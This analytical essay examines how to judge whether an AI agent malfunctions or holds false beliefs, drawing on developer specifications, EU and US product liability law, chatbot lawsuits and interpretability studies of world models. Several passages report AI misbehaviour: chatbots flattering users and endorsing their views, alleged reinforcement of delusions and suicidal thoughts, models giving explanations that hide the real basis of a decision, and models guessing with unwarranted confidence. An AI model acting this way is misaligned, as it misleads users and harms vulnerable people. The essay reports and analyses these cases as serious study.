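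A training objective need not have anything to do with truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could supply. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A true statement about a village with no article would count as a hallucination, while a wrong date copied from an article would not. The definition is useful for proving theorems, but a reader who wants accurate information about the village needs a different one.

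Most trained agents are also trained on more than one objective. A chatbot's developer may train it first to imitate text, then to produce answers that human raters prefer, and then to solve problems that a computer can mark. The answer "I don't know" might please the raters but score nothing on the marked problems. An examiner who relies on the training objective has to specify which one, and the training history does not determine that choice.

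The most serious objection is that people choose the training objective and can choose badly. An agent that scores highly in an unforeseen way is flawless by this standard, even if it competently pursues a goal nobody wanted it to have. Only failures to learn would count as faults. Engineers need to know the objective to understand and repair an agent, but they cannot use it to discover that the objective itself was a mistake.

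### What developers say they intended

For that, they need some record of what the developer wanted. Two large developers of language models now publish one. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI proposed the first version in 2024, product manager Joanne Jang said it would help distinguish more clearly between intended behaviour and bugs, The Verge Today reported. That version included expressing uncertainty as a default behaviour. A model that presents a 50% guess as a fact departs from that default, even if the guess scores well.

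The Model Spec also classifies the ways a model can go wrong. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a model makes an "execution error" only when it understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. If it misunderstands what the user wants, it has a "misaligned goal". Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight and means the cheapest with a suitcase included. An assistant that understands this but adds up the prices wrongly has made an execution error. An assistant that ignores luggage because it believes the user has none has a misaligned goal, although its only fault is a false belief about the user. The label therefore doesn't imply that the agent has a value its designer would reject. The commentary calls the scheme reasonable but suggests subdividing "misaligned goals" by why the model is trying to do the wrong thing.

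*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority when other guidance conflicts with it. In the preface, the company acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. It promises to be open about such departures, for example in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models.

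In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, and to prioritize this even over ethics. Anthropic explains that current models can make mistakes or cause harm through "mistaken beliefs, flaws in their values, or limited understanding of context". It therefore wants humans to be able to correct the model whether its beliefs are false or its values are flawed.

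Published intentions have two advantages over the training objective. An answer that scored well in training can still fall short of them, and they are close to the standard that McKay and Dennett apply to watches. But Bolex also warrants the accuracy of its watches, whereas Anthropic states an intention and adds that Claude may not live up to it. If Claude states a falsehood with unjustified confidence, it has failed to do what Anthropic wanted, but Anthropic has not broken a promise.

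These documents are also much less precise than a watch's tolerance. The constitution asks for high standards of honesty, and the first Model Spec asked for expressions of uncertainty, but neither document specifies how sure a model must be to answer without a warning. One engineer might put the threshold at 60% and another at 95%, and both could claim to be following the document. Confidence targets like those Kalai and colleagues propose would settle this, since a developer that published t = 0.75 would show which guesses it regards as failures. The developer could also measure how often its model met the target. OpenAI already measures how well its models adhere to the Spec, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions early results.

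Some developers publish no such document, and those that do can revise it, so an examiner should use the version in force when the developer trained or released the model. Even that version records only what one party wanted. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that it is unclear for now what Claude's constitution means for the average user.

### The safety a person may expect

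Product law gives the user a standard that does not depend on the maker's intentions. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires, so unrealistic hopes don't count. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable uses and the particular needs of its intended users. A chatbot advertised as a health adviser would have to meet a higher standard on medical questions than one advertised for writing poetry.

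The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), give 9 December, the date before a correction in May 2026.) It counts software as a product, and its preamble treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

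A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence is hard to apply to software that keeps learning after its sale. A household robot might leave the factory with an accurate world-model, then find the gate at the top of the customer's stairs shut every time for a month. It learns to treat the gate as always shut and stops checking, which saves a little time on each trip. If the gate is open one day and the robot falls on somebody, the maker could argue that the defect arose in the customer's house, because the robot formed its false belief there.

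Two provisions weaken that argument. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects the product. And the maker cannot use the defence if the defect is due to software within its control, or to the lack of an update that was necessary for safety. A maker that can supply updates counts as having control, so the robot's maker would probably be liable if it could still update the software. It might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. That would be hard to prove, since a tester could have revealed the defect by opening a gate.

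The directive mentions malfunction only in its rules on proof. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, but a court must presume it if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary circumstances or during foreseeable use. The directive does not define the phrase, but a robot that drives through a closed glass door would presumably qualify. A false answer in fluent prose is a harder case because it looks like a true one. Another rule may help the injured person there. A court also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person has shown that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

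As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act, a separate law, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not define "malfunctioning" either, but that matters less because the definition also covers an "incident". If a system works exactly as its developer trained it to and somebody dies as a result, the death counts as a serious incident whether or not the system malfunctioned.

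A major strength of this standard is that a maker cannot simply opt out of it. The directive bars contracts from excluding or limiting liability towards an injured person, so printing "may lose up to an hour a day" on the box has less effect than it would under the warranty standard. The label may still have some effect, because labels and instructions help determine what people are entitled to expect.

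However, the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data that people use professionally. An invented birthday that merely embarrasses somebody gives no right to compensation. An agent can be badly wrong about the world for years without being defective in this sense, as long as nobody gets hurt.

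People also have little experience of what to expect from these systems, and they may like the faults. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* reports a March 2026 study in *Science*, which found that eleven AI models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, such responses could leave people more convinced that they were right. These users have received worse information than they were entitled to, but they are unlikely to complain.

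### Manufacturing defects, design defects and the alternative design

Under American product liability law, which varies by state, a maker can be held strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* lists three grounds for this: design defects, manufacturing defects and failure to warn. It also quotes the California Supreme Court's reason for strict liability, that manufacturers should bear the costs of injuries from defective products because the injured people are "powerless to protect themselves".

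The usual definitions come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line has a manufacturing defect. If every car of that model has its brake line next to the exhaust pipe, where it overheats, and the maker could reasonably have put the line somewhere else, the model has a design defect. Not every state requires proof of an alternative design. In some cases, California lets the injured person argue instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

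Copies of a trained model normally have identical weights, so if one copy invents facts about medicines, every copy will. This looks like a design defect, but it might also be a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the product's "intended design". It is unclear what the intended design is when nobody designed the weights. A plaintiff could argue that it is the one in the developer's published specification. Every copy would then depart from it, and the plaintiff would not have to show that a better design existed. The developer would reply that it intended to release exactly the weights it released. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of lecture slides, covers both design-defect and manufacturing-defect claims against chatbots.

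The reasonable alternative design test is stricter than the condition Floridi and colleagues set for misfunction, which requires only that a harmless alternative be possible in principle. Under the legal test, the alternative must also be reasonable, which depends on how much the change would cost and how useful the product would remain.

An example from Kalai and colleagues shows what such a comparison involves for an agent that saves computation. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. Language models process text in chunks because this takes less computation than processing it letter by letter, and this word may reach the model as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word and reliably counts correctly. This alternative design needs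 more computation for each question. Few people would think that miscounting letters makes it unreasonable to sell the model that uses less computation. If the same shortcut led it to misread the doses on prescriptions, the extra computation would be well justified.

European law is more cautious about the same comparison. Under the directive, the existence of a better product does not by itself make another product defective, so R1 would not make V3 defective just by being on the market.

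### Rulings on chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Before an American court can apply any of these tests to a chatbot, it has to decide whether the chatbot is a product, because product liability does not cover services. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the makers of an app that lets people talk to artificial characters after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued, among other things, that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* says the court found that the app is a product for product liability claims if the defect arises from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

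Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) groups the ruling with decisions in which courts look at what software does and how its makers designed it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says that whether the chatbot was a product remained an open question, and that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

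The distinction between design and expression matters for false answers. A false sentence about a medicine is an expression, so a claim that rests on the sentence alone may fail. The same conversation could also give rise to a claim that the developer rewarded its model for guessing, which concerns the design.

A social media case shows that the distinction can hold up in court. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the court's finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content the platform carried. Meta said it expected a higher court to reverse the ruling. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because users write most of what appears on Instagram,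 whereas a chatbot produces its own text.

AI companies continue to contest the point. The National Law Review reports that plaintiffs in a group of California cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and blame its "sycophantic design". OpenAI has described ChatGPT there as a "software based service", and The National Law Review expects that description to decide the matter if a court accepts it. In May 2026, Google argued that product liability is unsuited to the changing outputs of chatbots (Mealey's, 2026, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*). In October, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one" (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November, it was still asking that court to dismiss the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026,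 *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Legislatures may decide first which standard applies. A New Jersey bill would treat AI chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to the title of an article on the website of EPIC, a privacy organisation. State governments are also using consumer protection law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. These suits use the company's public statements as evidence of what users could expect.

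The court in *Garcia* decided only that the claims could go forward, and the OpenAI motions are attempts to stop claims at the same early stage. Neither gives an examiner a definition of a defective language model.

### One wrong answer under each standard

Several of the newer suits concern medical advice. In one, a Florida pastor named Scott Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026, according to Business Standard. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him false advice about dizziness and other symptoms and discouraged him from seeking care before a life-threatening pulmonary event. The facts are in dispute, so an invented case is better for comparing the standards.

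Suppose a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can safely take two medicines together. The model's best answer is "yes", which has a 50% chance of being right, and it gives that answer without any warning. The answer is wrong, and she ends up in hospital. In its published specification, the developer asks the model to express uncertainty, but the developer's scoring gave 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know".

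| Standard | What the examiner asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Did the answer score better on average than "I don't know"? | Yes, 0.5 against 0, so the model worked |
| Developer's stated intention | Did the model express its uncertainty? | No, so it malfunctioned |
| EU directive | Was the chatbot as safe as she was entitled to expect? | Probably not, if the maker could foresee medical questions |
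| US law on manufacturing defects | Did the chatbot depart from its intended design? | No, if the intended design is the weights; yes, if it is the specification |
| US law on design defects | Would a reasonable alternative design have reduced the risk? | Probably, if the plaintiff can show that one would have worked |

If the developer had deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the verdict in the first row would change, since the guess would be worth −1. The other verdicts would stay much the same, because the patient received the same answer. If she had asked for a stranger's birthday instead, the model would still have departed from the specification, but she would have had no injury and therefore no claim under the directive.

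The last row depends on evidence about the alternative. The plaintiff might propose the same model, trained with confidence targets. The maker would point out that such a model is less helpful. Over 100 questions like hers, the guessing model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, while a model with a threshold of 75% answers none of them. Guessing would be the better design in a quiz app, but for questions about medicines, most people would prefer a model that told them to ask a pharmacist.

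An examiner choosing between a bug, a trade-off and a rejected value should start with the developer's intention, because all three depend on how the agent compares with what the developer wanted. The training objective then helps explain why the agent differs. If the developer copied its scoring from a popular test and never considered the consequences of a wrong answer, the scoring contains a bug. If the developer knew about the wrong answers and accepted them for the sake of the right ones, it made a trade-off, though perhaps a reckless one for medical questions. If the model learned to value sounding certain over being right, and the developer wanted the reverse, the model may have a rejected value.

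Who should pay for the injury is a separate question, which falls under product law. The patient can still have a claim even if the developer made the trade-off deliberately and documented it well, because she never agreed to it.

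## Whether the machine holds the belief and whether it is false

The chatbot's "yes" to the patient about her two medicines had only a 50% chance of being right. If the model's internal state matched those odds, it did not treat the combination as safe, and anyone who searched it would have found no false belief about the medicines, even though the answer suggested one.

A wrong output therefore does not establish whether the agent holds the corresponding false belief. To find out, an examiner needs to know what else the agent would do with the same information, and sometimes what happens inside it.

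### Belief, idealisation, acceptance and action policy

Suppose a warehouse robot makes fifty urgent deliveries to the floor above and takes the ramp every time, although the lift works and is quicker. Someone watching could explain the fifty trips in at least four ways. The most obvious is that the robot believes the lift is broken.

| Explanation | What happens inside the robot | What would reveal it |
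|---|---|---|
| Belief | Its world-model lists the lift as broken | It waits at a blocked ramp instead of trying the lift |
| Idealisation | Its planner leaves out the lift to shorten the search for a route | It puts the lift back on the map when the ramp is blocked |
| Acceptance for a purpose | It plans urgent deliveries as if the lift were broken, because a delay would be costly | It counts on the lift when it plans other deliveries |
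| Cautious action policy | It puts the chance of a breakdown at 1% and avoids the lift because a breakdown would be very costly | It takes the lift when a technician is standing by |

An idealisation sometimes exists only in the designer's mind. The designer of the Newtonian program may regard Newton's formula as a convenience, but unless the program can switch formulas for fast-moving objects, it treats Newtonian mechanics as true in every problem it receives.

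*Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that acceptance, as well as belief, guides practical reasoning. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. For example, a traveller with a flight to catch may plan as if the train to the airport will be late, and leave home an hour early. If a friend offered her an even bet, she would bet on the train being on time. She accepts that it will be late but doesn't believe it. Bratman also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence, and the traveller is doing more than either because she actually leaves home early.

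The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction. He held that acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, whereas belief is involuntary and comes in degrees. It is hard to say what would count as voluntary in a robot, but an engineer can check whether the robot stores a degree of confidence. If it stores a 70% chance that a door is open but treats the door as open when it plans a route, it accepts that the door is open and believes it only to a degree. Lem's homeostats, which act on uncertain information as if it were certain, may be doing the same, although Lem called this belief.

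One can also accept a probability. Lennertz (2022) applies acceptance to people whose evidence supports only an imprecise degree of belief but who identify with a precise one. A forecasting program might have evidence that the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%, and calculate with 40% to avoid carrying a range through every step. It would be a mistake to say that this program falsely believes the chance is exactly 40%.

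A smoke alarm is the standard example of a cautious policy. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and an undetected fire does 1,000. Ringing is worthwhile when 1,000 × p is greater than 1 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a fire, so the alarm should ring whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. If it rings 100 times when the chance is 1%, there will be about 99 false alarms and one fire. The false alarms do 99 units of harm in total, and the warning prevents 1,000. The alarm makes many errors because it is set to ring at low probabilities, so the errors don't show that it has an exaggerated belief in fires. McKay and Dennett call such policies "doxastically noncommittal", meaning that the policies commit the agent to no belief, and exclude them from their account of misbelief.

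With a flexible agent, an examiner can change the stakes and see whether its behaviour changes. A household alarm has a fixed threshold, so the examiner has to look at what depends on its signal. If the signal only sounds a bell, there is little reason to say that a belief is involved. If it also leads the building's computer to record fire damage on the third floor and order new carpets, the system as a whole is treating the fire as real.

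Looking at the whole system can also show that an agent does not hold a false belief. McKay and Dennett mention car mirrors that give a wider view but make objects appear farther away than they are. A driver who allows for this has an accurate belief about the distance of the car behind. A robot may likewise store a distorted distance in one component and correct it in another, so finding a false number in its memory is not enough to establish what it believes.

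### Looking for beliefs inside a language model

We usually find out what people believe by asking them. This works less well with language models, which can produce a sentence for many reasons besides believing it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations. The model could base a recommendation on race or gender but mention only experience in its explanation. The paper cites research showing that it is easy to justify a model's decisions in ways that do not match how it made them.

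Economists have a method for making honesty pay, but it depends on the person wanting the money. Someone states a probability x for an event and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. If she really thinks the probability is p, her expected payment is

1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²,

which is highest when x = p. With a true opinion of 70%, she can expect 79 cents if she says 70% and only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the payment and might not care about money if it could. A developer could use the formula as a training score, but this would change the model as well as measuring it.

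They propose looking inside instead. Researchers can read every number that a model computes on its way to an answer, and they can train a separate program, called a probe, to work out from those numbers whether the model represents a sentence as true. This is like using a brain scan to tell whether somebody believes a claim. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling what the probe finds a belief:

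1. Accuracy: the representation is mostly correct on questions to which the model ought to know the answer.
2. Coherence: its contents fit together. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and harmless rewording should make no difference.
3. Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants.
4. Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

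Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a probe has found a representation of truth. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. We can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, we know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even without knowing which. But a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of truth.

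The evidence on uniformity is discouraging, though Herrmann and Levinstein call it weak. They report an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which positive and negative statements about cities seemed to need different decoding methods. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and observe the output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day, and researchers change its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state.

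Requiring a probe to be accurate is compatible with using it to find a false belief, because an examiner can develop it on settled questions and then apply it to the disputed one. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. But the probe may stop working on the disputed question, in which case a reading of "false belief" would come from a fault in the probe. A model with a deliberately implanted, known false belief would make a better test case than one merely assumed to know its facts.

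*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection to probes. Researchers may be able to read several different descriptions of the world from the same internal numbers, and an ordinary probe cannot tell which of them the model uses. Tests of whether the model uses a particular description answer part of this objection. But as Herrmann and Levinstein admit, no comprehensive tests of this kind exist, because nobody has a good overall account of how a language model arrives at its output. The alternative is to study how the model behaves when its task changes.

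### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, could learn a city's map from directions alone. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest". The researchers took the endpoints from records of New York taxi rides and generated the routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and a larger one learned from 91 million random walks through the streets.

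Both models did very well by ordinary measures. Their top-ranked next move was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-paths model's routes were the shortest possible, even for pairs of endpoints not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why such figures can mislead. Players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move, since no column is full in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of all possible positions. The program has no beliefs about the board, so it would be a mistake to credit it with the false belief that every column has room.

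The researchers therefore devised stricter tests. In one, they gave a transformer two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether it allowed the same continuations after each. A model with a correct map would score 1. The random-walks model scored 0.50 and the shortest-paths model 0.10. GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, had a similar weakness. It solved every seating puzzle that had a fully specified answer, but scored only 0.21 when tested on whether it allowed the same continuations after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible.

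They also drew the map that each transformer's routes implied. For the random-walks model, they generated routes between 6,400 pairs of points and added streets wherever the routes required them. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether occasional random errors could explain this, they took correct routes and corrupted them at random, at the same rate as the transformer's errors. The map from the corrupted routes looked much more like Manhattan than the transformer's map did.

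Then they introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen move with another legal one and let the model continue from there.

| Measure | Shortest-paths model | Random-walks model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each step | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

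The two models are indistinguishable in the first row. On ordinary rides, a passenger would have no reason to prefer either, and would discover the difference only at the first road closure. The practical lesson is that a system can predict well on familiar inputs despite having a bad model of the world, and detecting this requires changing the conditions.

### A correct map and a lost driver

Failure under changed conditions can have other causes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal state of the random-walks model and found an accurate map. From that state, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. A probe also correctly predicted where a legal move would lead in 89.2% of cases at intersections left out of its training.

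To check that the model used this map, the researchers changed its internal state to indicate that the taxi was at a different intersection beside the destination, then recorded the model's next move. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. When they inserted random intersections instead, it chose that turn in 8% of cases. By the standards of accuracy and use, this is good evidence that the model has a map.

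Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets implied by the model's directions to the way it keeps track of its position. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal state, so their representations overlap. On most rides, the signal for the current intersection is strong enough to stand out. It becomes weak when a ride has already lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away, which almost never happened in training. The signals for other intersections then interfere, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at one of them but impossible at the taxi's actual location. The random corruption used in the earlier study would not have reproduced errors that cluster on such rides.

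On this account, when the model has a false belief, it is about the model's own position and may last only a few moves. That description doesn't fit about a quarter of the illegal moves, in which the correct intersection was still the most active in the model's internal state but other intersections influenced the choice.

Many of the model's mistakes about the taxi's position never showed in the route. The model represents intersections similarly if they have the same legal moves, so when it confuses two of them, it often makes a turn that is legal at both. An examiner who watches only the route would miss these false beliefs.

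The researchers also tried to fix the problem by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout each ride. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a test with adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The improvement supports their diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

In the shortest-paths model, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard. (In the original study, a probe had found the right intersection in 91% of examples from this model, so the result depends on the method and on whether one counts examples or intersections.) The model did have usable information about the direction of its destination. It may have no map, and may navigate using only that direction and a stock of familiar turns. Researchers can use such a model's route directions to reconstruct the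 map it would need if it used one, but that map is weak evidence that the model holds false beliefs about particular streets.

Both taxi models fail when there are enough detours, but their failures need different descriptions and remedies. More varied routes might give the shortest-paths model a map, while the random-walks model needs training on long rides far from the destination. These are small networks in a world that never changes, and large language models are harder to inspect. But Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Michael Lepori and others, who found that language models can learn a representation from a prompt and then sometimes fail to use it.

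### The orbit model and Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, using 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Newton's law of gravitation states that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

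where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the transformer had learned anything like this, the researchers gave it some additional training in which it had to predict forces. They reasoned that a model with Newton's law already inside it would need only a few examples. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the predictions, and repeated this for five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies. They got five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one galaxy, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions led the same program to Newton's law every time.

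The experiment is good evidence that the transformer had not learned Newton's law in a form that it could apply to a new task, but much weaker evidence that it had learned five false laws of gravity instead. Vafa and colleagues say only that it extrapolates "as if" it constructed a different law for each sample. The transformer had never needed to represent force before the additional training, and a program that searches for formulas will usually return one even if there is no law to find.

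A result from the board game Othello in the same paper suggests what such a model may learn instead. The researchers took networks trained to predict the next move and trained them further to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they were first trained on. This is a plausible way to economise, but it fails when a question depends on the squares they got wrong, such as which player has more pieces.

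*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to the way it received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting representation, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this well. A simple probe for position scored an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. A model without reliable distances is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

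Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding small errors to the inputs so that the models learned to recover from mistakes. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With only two, they represented the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, they represented the force less accurately (about 0.9) but captured the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). Liu and colleagues call this second kind of model Keplerian, because the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The Keplerian models also made more accurate predictions.

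### When an approximation is false

Failing to learn Newton's law does not make the Keplerian transformer's model false, because the simulated planets do move in ellipses. A description can leave out a cause and still be true. An examiner who counted every departure from fundamental physics as a false belief would find false beliefs in every agent. Some planning models leave out most of the agent's surroundings by design.

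The ellipse would become a false belief if the agent relied on it where it did not hold. For example, if an orbiting spacecraft fires its engine and the agent still uses the old ellipse to predict its path, the agent is treating a regularity of undisturbed orbits as if it applied to all motion. The agent treats the ellipse as an idealisation if it instead stops using it and asks for new measurements. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model based on forces could handle situations far outside its training, but they did not test this.

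A small error in a stored number does not always make an agent's belief false, because few agents need to believe that a measurement is exact. McKay and Dennett, by contrast, count even the smallest error as a misbelief. Suppose two robots have maps that give the width of a doorway as 80 centimetres when it is 79.6. If the first robot is 79.8 centimetres wide and hits the frame trying to drive through, it has treated the figure as exact, and its belief is false. If the second robot always allows for an error of one centimetre, it assumes only that the doorway is at least 79 centimetres wide, which is true. Both robots store the same number, so the examiner has to find out how much precision each one relies on before calling either of them wrong.

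## What the false belief saves and what it costs

The robot that hits the door frame has a false belief about the doorway, but its maker may still be right to leave the map uncorrected. Measuring every doorway to the millimetre takes time, and saving that time may matter more than a few scratched frames. To decide, an examiner has to express the saving and the damage in the same units. She also has to compare the shortcut with other programs the robot's computer could have run, because a shortcut that beats exact reasoning may still be worse than one of those.

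### A shortcut, an exact model and a check

Suppose a delivery company uses an agent to predict whether each parcel will fit in a locker. The agent can run a full model, which reconstructs the parcel's shape from photographs and is right 99% of the time. Or it can run a simplified model, which treats every parcel as a rectangular box and is right 95% of the time. Each prediction costs 0.5 with the full model and 0.02 with the box model, counting both electricity and delay. If a right answer is worth v in the same units, the average net value of a prediction is

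accuracy × v − price.

When v is 10, the company earns 9.5 − 0.02 = 9.48 with the box model and 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.40 with the full model, so it does better with the false assumption. The full model's extra accuracy is worth 0.04 × v and costs 0.48, so it is the better choice when v is above 12. A company that only has to drive an occasional parcel back to the depot might set v at 10, while one that delivers urgent medicines might set it at 100.

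Adding a quick check for parcels with a bulging or irregular outline reduces these errors. The check takes 0.01 units of computation per parcel and sends 10% of parcels to the full model, including four-fifths of those that the box model would get wrong. The box model errs on 5% of parcels, so the check catches 4% and misses 1%. If the full model errs on 1% of the parcels it receives, that adds another 0.1%. The combined design is therefore right 98.9% of the time and uses an average of 0.02 + 0.01 + (10% × 0.5) = 0.08 units per parcel.

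| Design | Accuracy | Price | Net value if v = 10 | Net value if v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99% | 0.50 | 9.40 | 98.50 |
| Box model | 95% | 0.02 | 9.48 | 94.98 |
| Box model with check | 98.9% | 0.08 | 9.81 | 98.82 |

The combined design beats both of the others whenever v is between about 1.5 and 420. At v = 10, the box model beats exact reasoning, but the combined design gains 0.33 more per parcel than the box model and could run on the same computer. A company that compared only the first two rows would miss this improvement. With the check, the agent also no longer believes that every parcel is a box. It uses the box as an idealisation and drops it where it is likely to fail.

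The result depends on how good the check is. If it picked 10% of parcels at random, accuracy would rise only to 95.4%, and at v = 10 the combined design would earn 9.46, slightly less than the box model alone. The parcels it picks may also be hard for the full model. If the full model erred on 5% of them instead of 1%, the combined design would earn 98.42 at v = 100, slightly less than the full model, though it would still do much better than the full model at v = 10.

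### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal standard. Their definition has four ingredients:

- M is the machine, and L is the set of all programs that M can run.
- **E** is the set of environments in which the agent may have to work, and each environment E has a probability p(E).
- U is a utility function, which assigns a number to everything that happens in the environment as a result of running the program.
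- V is the program's expected utility. For a program l, V(l) = Σ p(E) × U(what happens when M runs l in E), where the sum covers every environment in **E**.

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program in L for which V(l) is as high as possible.

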